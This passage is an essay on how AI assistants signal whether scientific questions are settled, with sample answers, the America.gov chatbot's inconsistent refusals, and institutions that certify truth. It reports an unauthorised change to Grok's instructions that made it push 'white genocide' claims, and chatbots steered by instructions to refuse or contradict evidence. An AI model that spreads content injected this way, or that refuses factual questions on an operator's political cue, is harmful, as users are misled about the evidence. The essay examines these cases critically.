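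If the same user repeats the objection more angrily, the assistant should hardly change the odds it gives, because repetition adds no new evidence. A user's claim to be a scientist deserves only slightly more weight, since anyone can type it. A new document can justify a larger change because the assistant can read it and check where it came from.

### Three model answers

Suppose that a user asks whether people are causing climate change, which is settled among scientists and disputed in politics.

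> Yes. Human activity, mainly burning coal, oil and gas, caused essentially all of the roughly 1.1°C of warming between the late nineteenth century and the 2010s. Almost no climate scientists dispute this, though some politicians do. In 2025 the US Environmental Protection Agency removed human causes from its main page on the subject, without citing new evidence. How fast to cut emissions, and who should pay, are political questions.

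The answer begins with "yes" because a reader who sees the dispute first may think the question is open. "Caused essentially all" is specific enough to check, whereas "contributed to" would be true even if humans had caused only 10% of the warming. The answer states the warming as a fact because "scientists believe" would make it sound like an opinion. "Almost no" is more accurate than "no", which a single known dissenter would disprove. The answer mentions the agency because the user may come across its page, and it includes "without citing new evidence" so that they can judge how much weight to give the change. The last sentence leaves the choice of policy to the user.

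Whether a daily glass of wine protects the heart is an open question.

> Nobody knows for sure whether light drinking protects the heart. In many studies, light drinkers had fewer heart attacks than people who didn't drink. But some of the non-drinkers had given up alcohol because they were ill, and studies of genes that affect drinking have mostly found no protection. No large, long trial has tested the question. Alcohol does raise the risk of several cancers, so it isn't a good idea to start drinking for your heart.

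The assistant can state the opening confidently because it describes the state of knowledge. It uses "had fewer heart attacks" for what researchers observed, since "were protected" would imply cause and effect. The next sentence gives the reasons for doubt instead of reporting that "experts disagree", so the user can see what kind of study would help. The assistant uses the firmer "does" for the cancer risk because that risk is much better established than the effect on the heart. It includes the risk because the user has to decide what to drink before the heart question is settled.

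For a question whose status has recently changed, suppose that the user asks whether anyone has proved the Riemann hypothesis.

> Yes. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof found with the AI model Claude, and computers have checked every step. Most books and web pages predate it and still call the problem unsolved. Mathematicians are still writing a version that people can follow in full. As of 5 December 2026, the Clay Mathematics Institute hadn't awarded its $1 million prize for the problem.

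The assistant writes "proof" rather than "claimed proof" because the computer checks are complete and "claimed" would suggest a doubt that specialists don't have. The date lets the user work out which sources are too old to mention the result. Without the sentence about books and web pages, a user who looked the problem up might think the assistant had invented the news. "As of 5 December 2026" applies to the prize, the part of the answer most likely to go out of date.

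If the user replies that everyone knows the problem is unsolved, the assistant should keep its answer and point to the Lean community's certificate. If the user instead shares a report of an error in the formal statement of the hypothesis, the assistant should read the report before answering again.

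## Who should have authority to declare a question settled?

Before an assistant can answer "yes" about climate change or "nobody knows for sure" about wine, somebody has to judge whether the question is settled. That could be a panel of scientists, a government agency, a court or the assistant's own developers. People often confuse three powers that such a body might have:

- **reporting**, which means stating what the evidence and the experts support at a given date
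- **deciding**, which means choosing what to do about it, such as which vaccines to recommend
- **compelling**, which means making other people repeat a statement or stopping them from contradicting it.

In July 2025 the EPA proposed to revoke its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, the legal basis for its limits on vehicle emissions. That September the US National Academies published a review, which they had funded themselves, concluding that the finding was accurate and the evidence for it had grown stronger. The EPA revoked the finding in February 2026, mainly arguing that the law doesn't let it regulate vehicles to address climate change. A court may yet rule that the agency read the law correctly, but that ruling wouldn't be evidence about whether greenhouse gases endanger public health.

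Governments can legitimately compel speech, as when they make cigarette companies print health warnings. But if a government makes every assistant give the same answer about a vaccine, the assistants' agreement adds no evidence beyond the government's own judgment. Alvin Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he says, so their agreement adds no evidence that he is right.

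### What happened at America.gov

On 29 September 2026 President Trump launched America.gov, a website where people can ask a chatbot about the federal government. The chatbot runs on Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok, and users are promised "simple answers only from official government sources", according to Gounder's *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*.

The official sources contradicted the president within hours. The chatbot told users that Joe Biden won the 2020 election and that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii, and it disagreed with Trump about climate change and term limits (Weissert, 2026, *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020*). *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (Legum, 2026) gives more examples. Trump had said in August that the country was requiring "72 jabs" for children, and the chatbot replied that it was not.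 He had also said that tens of thousands of farms went bankrupt under Biden. The chatbot gave a far lower figure of 139 for 2023, though this counts only the type of bankruptcy reserved for farmers and fishermen.

Then some of the answers stopped.

| When | Question | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 29 September, morning | Have grocery prices come down sharply? | No, with official price data |
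| Tuesday afternoon | The same | Refusal |
| Tuesday evening | Similar questions | Answers again |
| Wednesday, about 9:15 a.m. | Who won in 2020? | Refusal for some users, "Biden" for others |
| Later on Wednesday | The same | "Biden" for a reporter who had met a refusal that morning |

The last two rows come from Lotz (2026), *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*. The refusals were inconsistent across subjects as well as over time. The Straits Times reported in *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) that on Wednesday the chatbot declined to discuss fraud in the 2020 election, which it had discussed the day before, but still rejected Trump's claim that Biden had caused the worst inflation ever.

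The headline on Weissert's article blames the White House for the refusals, but nobody has established that. David Nesting, a former federal technology official, gave Lotz three innocent explanations: a model may answer or refuse a borderline political question by chance, Gemini and Grok may handle the same question differently, and the site can reuse a stored answer for up to two hours. Stored answers could explain repeated refusals, but not the first one. Chance is also a weak explanation for the refusal about grocery prices, which are hardly a borderline topic for a site that offers official statistics. A temporary change to the chatbot's instructions would fit the timing well, but so might a switch from one model to the other. The White House said only that it would keep updating the site. The General Services Administration did not immediately respond to questions about the rules that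 limit what the chatbot will discuss.

A chatbot limited to official sources can mislead people about science in a way that is harder to notice than a refusal, because they may mistake the official positions it reports for the state of the evidence. The America.gov chatbot's health answers cite agencies that Kennedy runs, including the CDC. Axios (2025) noted that the CDC's career scientists reportedly had no say in the agency's 2025 page on autism. Gounder, a physician and CBS News correspondent, has asked the chatbot 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other health subjects.

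Limiting the sources doesn't determine the answer, because the government's websites hold both versions of the EPA's page on climate change. Whoever chooses which documents to search, or how to rank them, in effect chooses the official position. The government's name on the site may also help an error spread. KFF's *AI in Health Care Moves Toward More Autonomous Roles* (2026) cites research suggesting that people can become more willing to share a false claim attributed to an authoritative source.

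### Does AI free patients from experts?

On the day of the launch, Kennedy told a summit of his Make America Healthy Again movement that AI would free people from "medical tyranny" by letting them check their own medical advice. He said that officials who say "Trust the experts" would never dominate them again (Perrone, 2026, *RFK Jr.'s embrace of AI confounds some MAHA allies and medical experts*).

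His best argument, in remarks quoted by Defend Public Health's *Whopper of the Week* (2026), which is hostile to him, was that a patient's record may be a thousand pages long and a doctor may have six minutes. A model can read all of it. That is a good reason to let patients use AI to find an overlooked test result or a dangerous combination of drugs, and it holds whether or not the medical profession is right about vaccines.

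Ezekiel Emanuel, a cancer specialist and bioethicist, told Perrone that Kennedy misunderstands the technology. He said models draw on the medical literature, so what the patient gets "is medical expertise". Robert Wachter of the University of California, San Francisco, agreed with Kennedy that AI will give patients more insight, but expects it will mostly support what doctors recommend. A spokeswoman for Kennedy's department replied that Emanuel had described one narrow use, and that the aim was to help people question their health data and make decisions with their doctors.

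Emanuel is right about how the main chatbots behave by default, and ChatGPT's answers on measles support him. But the viXra experiment showed that a few instructions can make the same kind of model contradict mainstream science. A patient who checks a doctor's advice with a chatbot is still deferring to the researchers whose papers the model learned from, and to whoever picked its sources and wrote its instructions.

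Kennedy also said, as an example, that if somebody says a vaccine will prevent infection and transmission, AI may say that it doesn't. That could be a fair correction for COVID-19 vaccines, whose protection against infection is partial and fades, but two doses of measles vaccine prevent about 97% of cases. An assistant would have to ask which vaccine he meant.

### Academies, agencies and courts

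Scientific academies and assessment panels have the strongest claim to declare a question settled. They gather specialists, show drafts to outside reviewers and publish their reasons, so readers can see how they reached a conclusion. But they are slow and cover few questions, and because they choose members from the fields they assess, they can miss a mistake that a whole field shares. Their reports can also hide disagreement, as geneticists writing for an academy did in 1956.

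Government agencies collect evidence that nobody else can, such as national counts of disease. They also have to make decisions whether or not the science is finished, and voters can remove the people in charge. Agencies are therefore the right bodies to decide policy, but their reports are vulnerable because a new leader who is entitled to change the policy can also change how the evidence is described. America.gov could correct Trump on grocery prices because the Bureau of Labor Statistics still publishes them. Trump had dismissed the bureau's head in August 2025, hours after a weak jobs report. An agency's reports deserve more trust when a minister can't easily dismiss its statisticians.

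Courts give a hostile expert the right to ask questions, which panels and agencies usually don't. In the 2000s, thousands of American families claimed compensation for autism that they attributed to vaccines. According to KFF, judges who specialise in vaccine injuries heard test cases representing these claims and found no link. They published long, reasoned decisions, which the families could appeal.

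A court ruling doesn't settle a scientific question, because a court has to resolve the dispute in front of it using the evidence the parties bring. In most civil cases the claimant only has to show that a claim is more likely than not, so a judge can properly accept something that scientists would call open. In 2012 a court in Rimini, Italy, wrongly ruled that the MMR vaccine had caused a boy's autism. An appeal court overturned the decision in 2015.

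Judges have a stronger case for deciding whether a question is settled when they are limiting what governments can compel businesses to say. American law lets the state require businesses to give "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what they sell. California wanted a cancer warning on glyphosate, a weedkiller that the WHO's cancer agency had called probably carcinogenic and the EPA had not. In 2023 a federal appeals court blocked the warning. The judges had to decide only whether experts were divided, not whether glyphosate causes cancer, and an outsider has a fair chance of telling whether experts are divided.

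### Companies, crowds and nobody

AI companies already report the status of more questions than any academy could, since every answer an assistant gives about science implies how settled the question is. They can correct an answer for all their users in a day, and their models can check some arguments directly, as with the Riemann hypothesis. But nobody appointed them, and they have interests of their own. According to Perrone, OpenAI and Anthropic helped sponsor Kennedy's summit, where sponsors paid up to $300,000 and more than a dozen other sponsors had business pending before the government. AI companies also have a direct stake in some scientific questions, such as whether chatbots harm children. On those, an assistant should rely on outside assessments and disclose its maker's interest.

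The case for letting users judge goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who in 1785 worked out how often a majority is right. If each of 101 people independently has a 55% chance of judging a claim correctly, the majority will be right about 84% of the time. With 1,001 people, it will be right more than 99.9% of the time. A crowd is also harder to bribe or threaten than a committee. But if each person's chance is 45%, the majority of 101 will be right 16% of the time, and adding people lowers that figure. On technical questions where a popular myth has spread, each person's chance may well be below half, and people who read the same posts don't judge independently. Wikipedia avoids much of this problem because its rules require editors to judge what reliable sources say, which ordinary people can often do well.

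The last option is to give no one this authority. Science has never had an official who closes questions, and John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that we can rely on our beliefs only if everyone has a standing invitation to prove them wrong. The Lean community's certificate for the Riemann proof fits this ideal because it has no legal force and outsiders can repeat the check. But most claims are harder to check, and an assistant still has to answer questions about them. If no other body has reported on a question, whoever wrote the assistant's instructions decides by default whether it is settled, and the public often doesn't know who that is.

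A sensible division would let any competent body report on whether a question is settled, but give none of them final authority. Elected governments would decide policy. They could compel assistants to make statements only if those were narrow, attributed to the government and subject to court review. An assistant could then say that a government is wrong about the evidence, but a pharmacist using it would still have to follow prescription law.

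### What voters may and may not choose

In *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), the philosopher Philip Kitcher sets out how far citizens should direct science. In what he calls "well-ordered science", researchers study the questions that representatives of all citizens would choose after learning from experts what research could achieve and listening to one another's needs. The representatives don't choose the answers. Kitcher rejects a simple vote on research because voters may not know what is possible.

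Philip Kitcher's *Science in a Democratic Society* (2011) describes "certification", by which a community adds a claim to the stock of knowledge that everyone may rely on. How probable the claim must be depends on the harm an error would do, so certification involves values as well as evidence. Kitcher therefore asks for transparency, meaning that outsiders should be able to see how experts certify claims and to accept those methods as their own.

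If values help determine how much evidence is enough, an elected government could argue that it should set that threshold, and for its own decisions it should. A minister may decide that a 90% probability of harm isn't enough to justify banning a chemical, but has no authority to declare that the probability is 50%. An assistant can separate the evidence from the government's judgment by giving the evidence first and then the threshold that a particular government has chosen, because a user with more at stake may want a different one.

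The political theorist Mark Brown objected in 2004 that Kitcher relies on an imagined discussion among ideal citizens, while real citizens need institutions they can take part in. His objection is fair, and it also applies to certification, because a method that outsiders *could* accept does little for public trust if nobody shows it to them.

### A tribunal for truthful AI

In *Truthful AI* (2021), Owain Evans, Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues considered having some institutions test AI systems before release and others judge their statements afterwards. The law on lying usually depends on what a speaker believed or intended, which is hard to establish for a language model. They therefore proposed that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have known this.

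The standard works rather well when knowledge changes. An assistant that called the exponential time hypothesis probably true in 2024 said something false, but it could hardly have known better. An assistant that calls the Riemann hypothesis unproved today without using its available search tool is negligent. The case is harder for an assistant with no search tool, which can't know about the proof but could feasibly give its cutoff and warn that the question's status may have changed.

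Evans and colleagues themselves warn that political interests could capture the judging bodies and use them for censorship and propaganda. They add that early standards may matter most because later ones will follow them. Overconfidence or capture could lead a tribunal to penalise the better answer. In March 2020, an overconfident tribunal that followed the WHO could have penalised an assistant for saying that COVID-19 was airborne. In 2026, a captured American tribunal under Kennedy could penalise an assistant for saying that vaccines don't cause autism.

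Having no such body also has risks, since a company may face no penalty for confident falsehoods that hurt people. Much of the benefit could be kept by letting the body penalise only errors that it can check against a document, such as an invented reference, a misquoted guideline or a retracted paper presented as sound. It would then have no power over which side an assistant takes on an open question. Officials could still choose which errors to pursue, so the body would have to publish its cases and let companies appeal to a court.

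### What governments already require

The United States has a rule of this sort, but only for language models the government buys. Trump's July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, told agencies to buy only models that meet two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is "incomplete or contradictory". Under "ideological neutrality", developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

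The Office of Management and Budget followed with guidance in December 2025. It requires agencies to write the principles into contracts, obtain documents from the seller that describe the model and its acceptable uses, and get a way for users to report outputs that break the principles. The order lets companies comply largely by disclosing information such as their system prompts and evaluations, without handing over model weights. If a company breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem in time, the agency can end the contract and charge the company for removing the model.

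The truth-seeking principle is reasonable as written, and close to the guidance in OpenAI's Model Spec. It prescribes no answer on any scientific question. But it is hard to apply, because someone has to judge when reliable information is incomplete. The CDC argues that studies "have not ruled out" a link between vaccines and autism, and by that standard the evidence would always be incomplete. On a better reading, an assistant acknowledges the uncertainty by stating its size, such as the Danish study's upper limit of a 2% higher risk. The order doesn't specify which reading applies, and the agency that signs the contract decides first.

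The order is also less neutral than its second principle. It lists "unconscious bias" among the ideological concepts it objects to, although psychologists study whether such bias exists and how much it affects behaviour. And it regulates the models agencies buy more directly than the instructions officials add to them. If officials did tell America.gov to stop discussing elections, a promise from Google or xAI to seek the truth would not have stopped them.

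China's rules reach much further, since they cover generative AI services offered to the public. Measures in force since August 2023 require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid, among other things, content that undermines state power. An early draft required all generated content to be true and accurate, which providers could not have guaranteed. The final text calls for effective steps to make it more accurate and reliable.

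A 2024 Chinese technical standard shows how a government can measure whether AI models obey it. Providers must keep a bank of at least 500 questions that a model should refuse and another 500 that it should not. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. Without the second limit, a cautious company would refuse everything near a forbidden subject. Such a test can't distinguish withholding a dangerous recipe from withholding an embarrassing fact, because both count as correct refusals.

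The European Union's AI Act requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI, but it sets no general test of whether a chatbot's answers are true.

### One mistake, millions of users

About one in four Americans asks AI health questions, and about 14 million have gone without a medical appointment because of what a chatbot told them, according to West Health-Gallup figures in George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026). When so many people rely on AI, it matters who gets a question wrong as well as how often.

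Suppose 10 million people ask the same question, and each source has a 1% chance of getting it wrong. If they ask thousands of doctors whose mistakes are independent, about 100,000 people will get a wrong answer. If they all ask one assistant that gives everyone the same reply, the expected number is still 100,000, but there is a 99% chance that nobody is misled and a 1% chance that all 10 million are.

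For some questions the second arrangement is much worse. Measles spreads when a community's vaccination rate falls below about 95%, so a mistake that discourages one family in a hundred everywhere from vaccinating may do less damage than one that discourages most families at once. A shared mistake is also harder to notice, because a friend who asks the same assistant gets the same answer. People repeat it online, where it becomes training text for the next model.

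A single assistant has one large advantage: its maker can correct it for everybody at once, whereas doctors can take years to abandon a practice that a trial has contradicted. But the same control can also spread errors. In May 2025 somebody at xAI changed Grok's instructions without permission, and the chatbot began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects. Users noticed within hours because the replies were bizarre, and the company soon reversed the change. A less obvious error, such as a slightly wrong drug dose, could have lasted much longer.

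Having assistants from several companies protects against error less than one might expect, because they learn from much of the same text and may search the same pages. A stale answer in one is likely to be in the others. Five assistants would all be wrong on only about one question in 10 billion if each had an independent 1% chance of error, but Elliot Kim and colleagues found in 2025 that when two language models were both wrong on one set of tests, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Using different kinds of sources is a better safeguard. A Danish registry study, a Japanese health agency and a computer-checked proof fail for different reasons, and an assistant can consult all three kinds even if its user relies on that assistant alone.

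Publishing reasons would make errors easier to find. The public should be able to see the status record of each disputed claim and a dated log of every change to an assistant's instructions on factual subjects. xAI began publishing Grok's prompts after the incident in May 2025. If America.gov had kept such a log, reporters could have checked within minutes whether officials had changed its instructions on 29 September. Some instructions, such as those that stop people from extracting weapon designs, have to stay secret, but an instruction about who won an election can be published.

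People also need somewhere to take objections. Meta's Oversight Board, which the company funds through a trust, offers a partial model. In April 2023 the board told Meta to reassess each of the roughly 80 COVID-19 claims it was then removing, and to publish any government requests behind the removals. The advice was sound, but it came almost two years after Facebook had dropped its ban on the claim that the virus was man-made, and the board couldn't force Meta to accept it.

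Anyone, whatever their qualifications, should be able to appeal an assessment of a scientific claim if they bring evidence that the original assessor didn't consider. Someone else should answer the appeal in public, by a deadline that is shorter when a mistake could injure people. The reply to an objection that brings nothing new can be a link to the last answer, because otherwise campaigners could keep every settled question under permanent review.

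Most people who get a wrong answer will never appeal it, because they don't know it was wrong. Unlike a newspaper, an AI company often has a record of who asked, so when an answer about a drug or a vaccine changes, the assistant could tell those users the next time they return. The company would have to keep health questions on file to do this, and some users would rather it didn't, so it should ask users for permission first.
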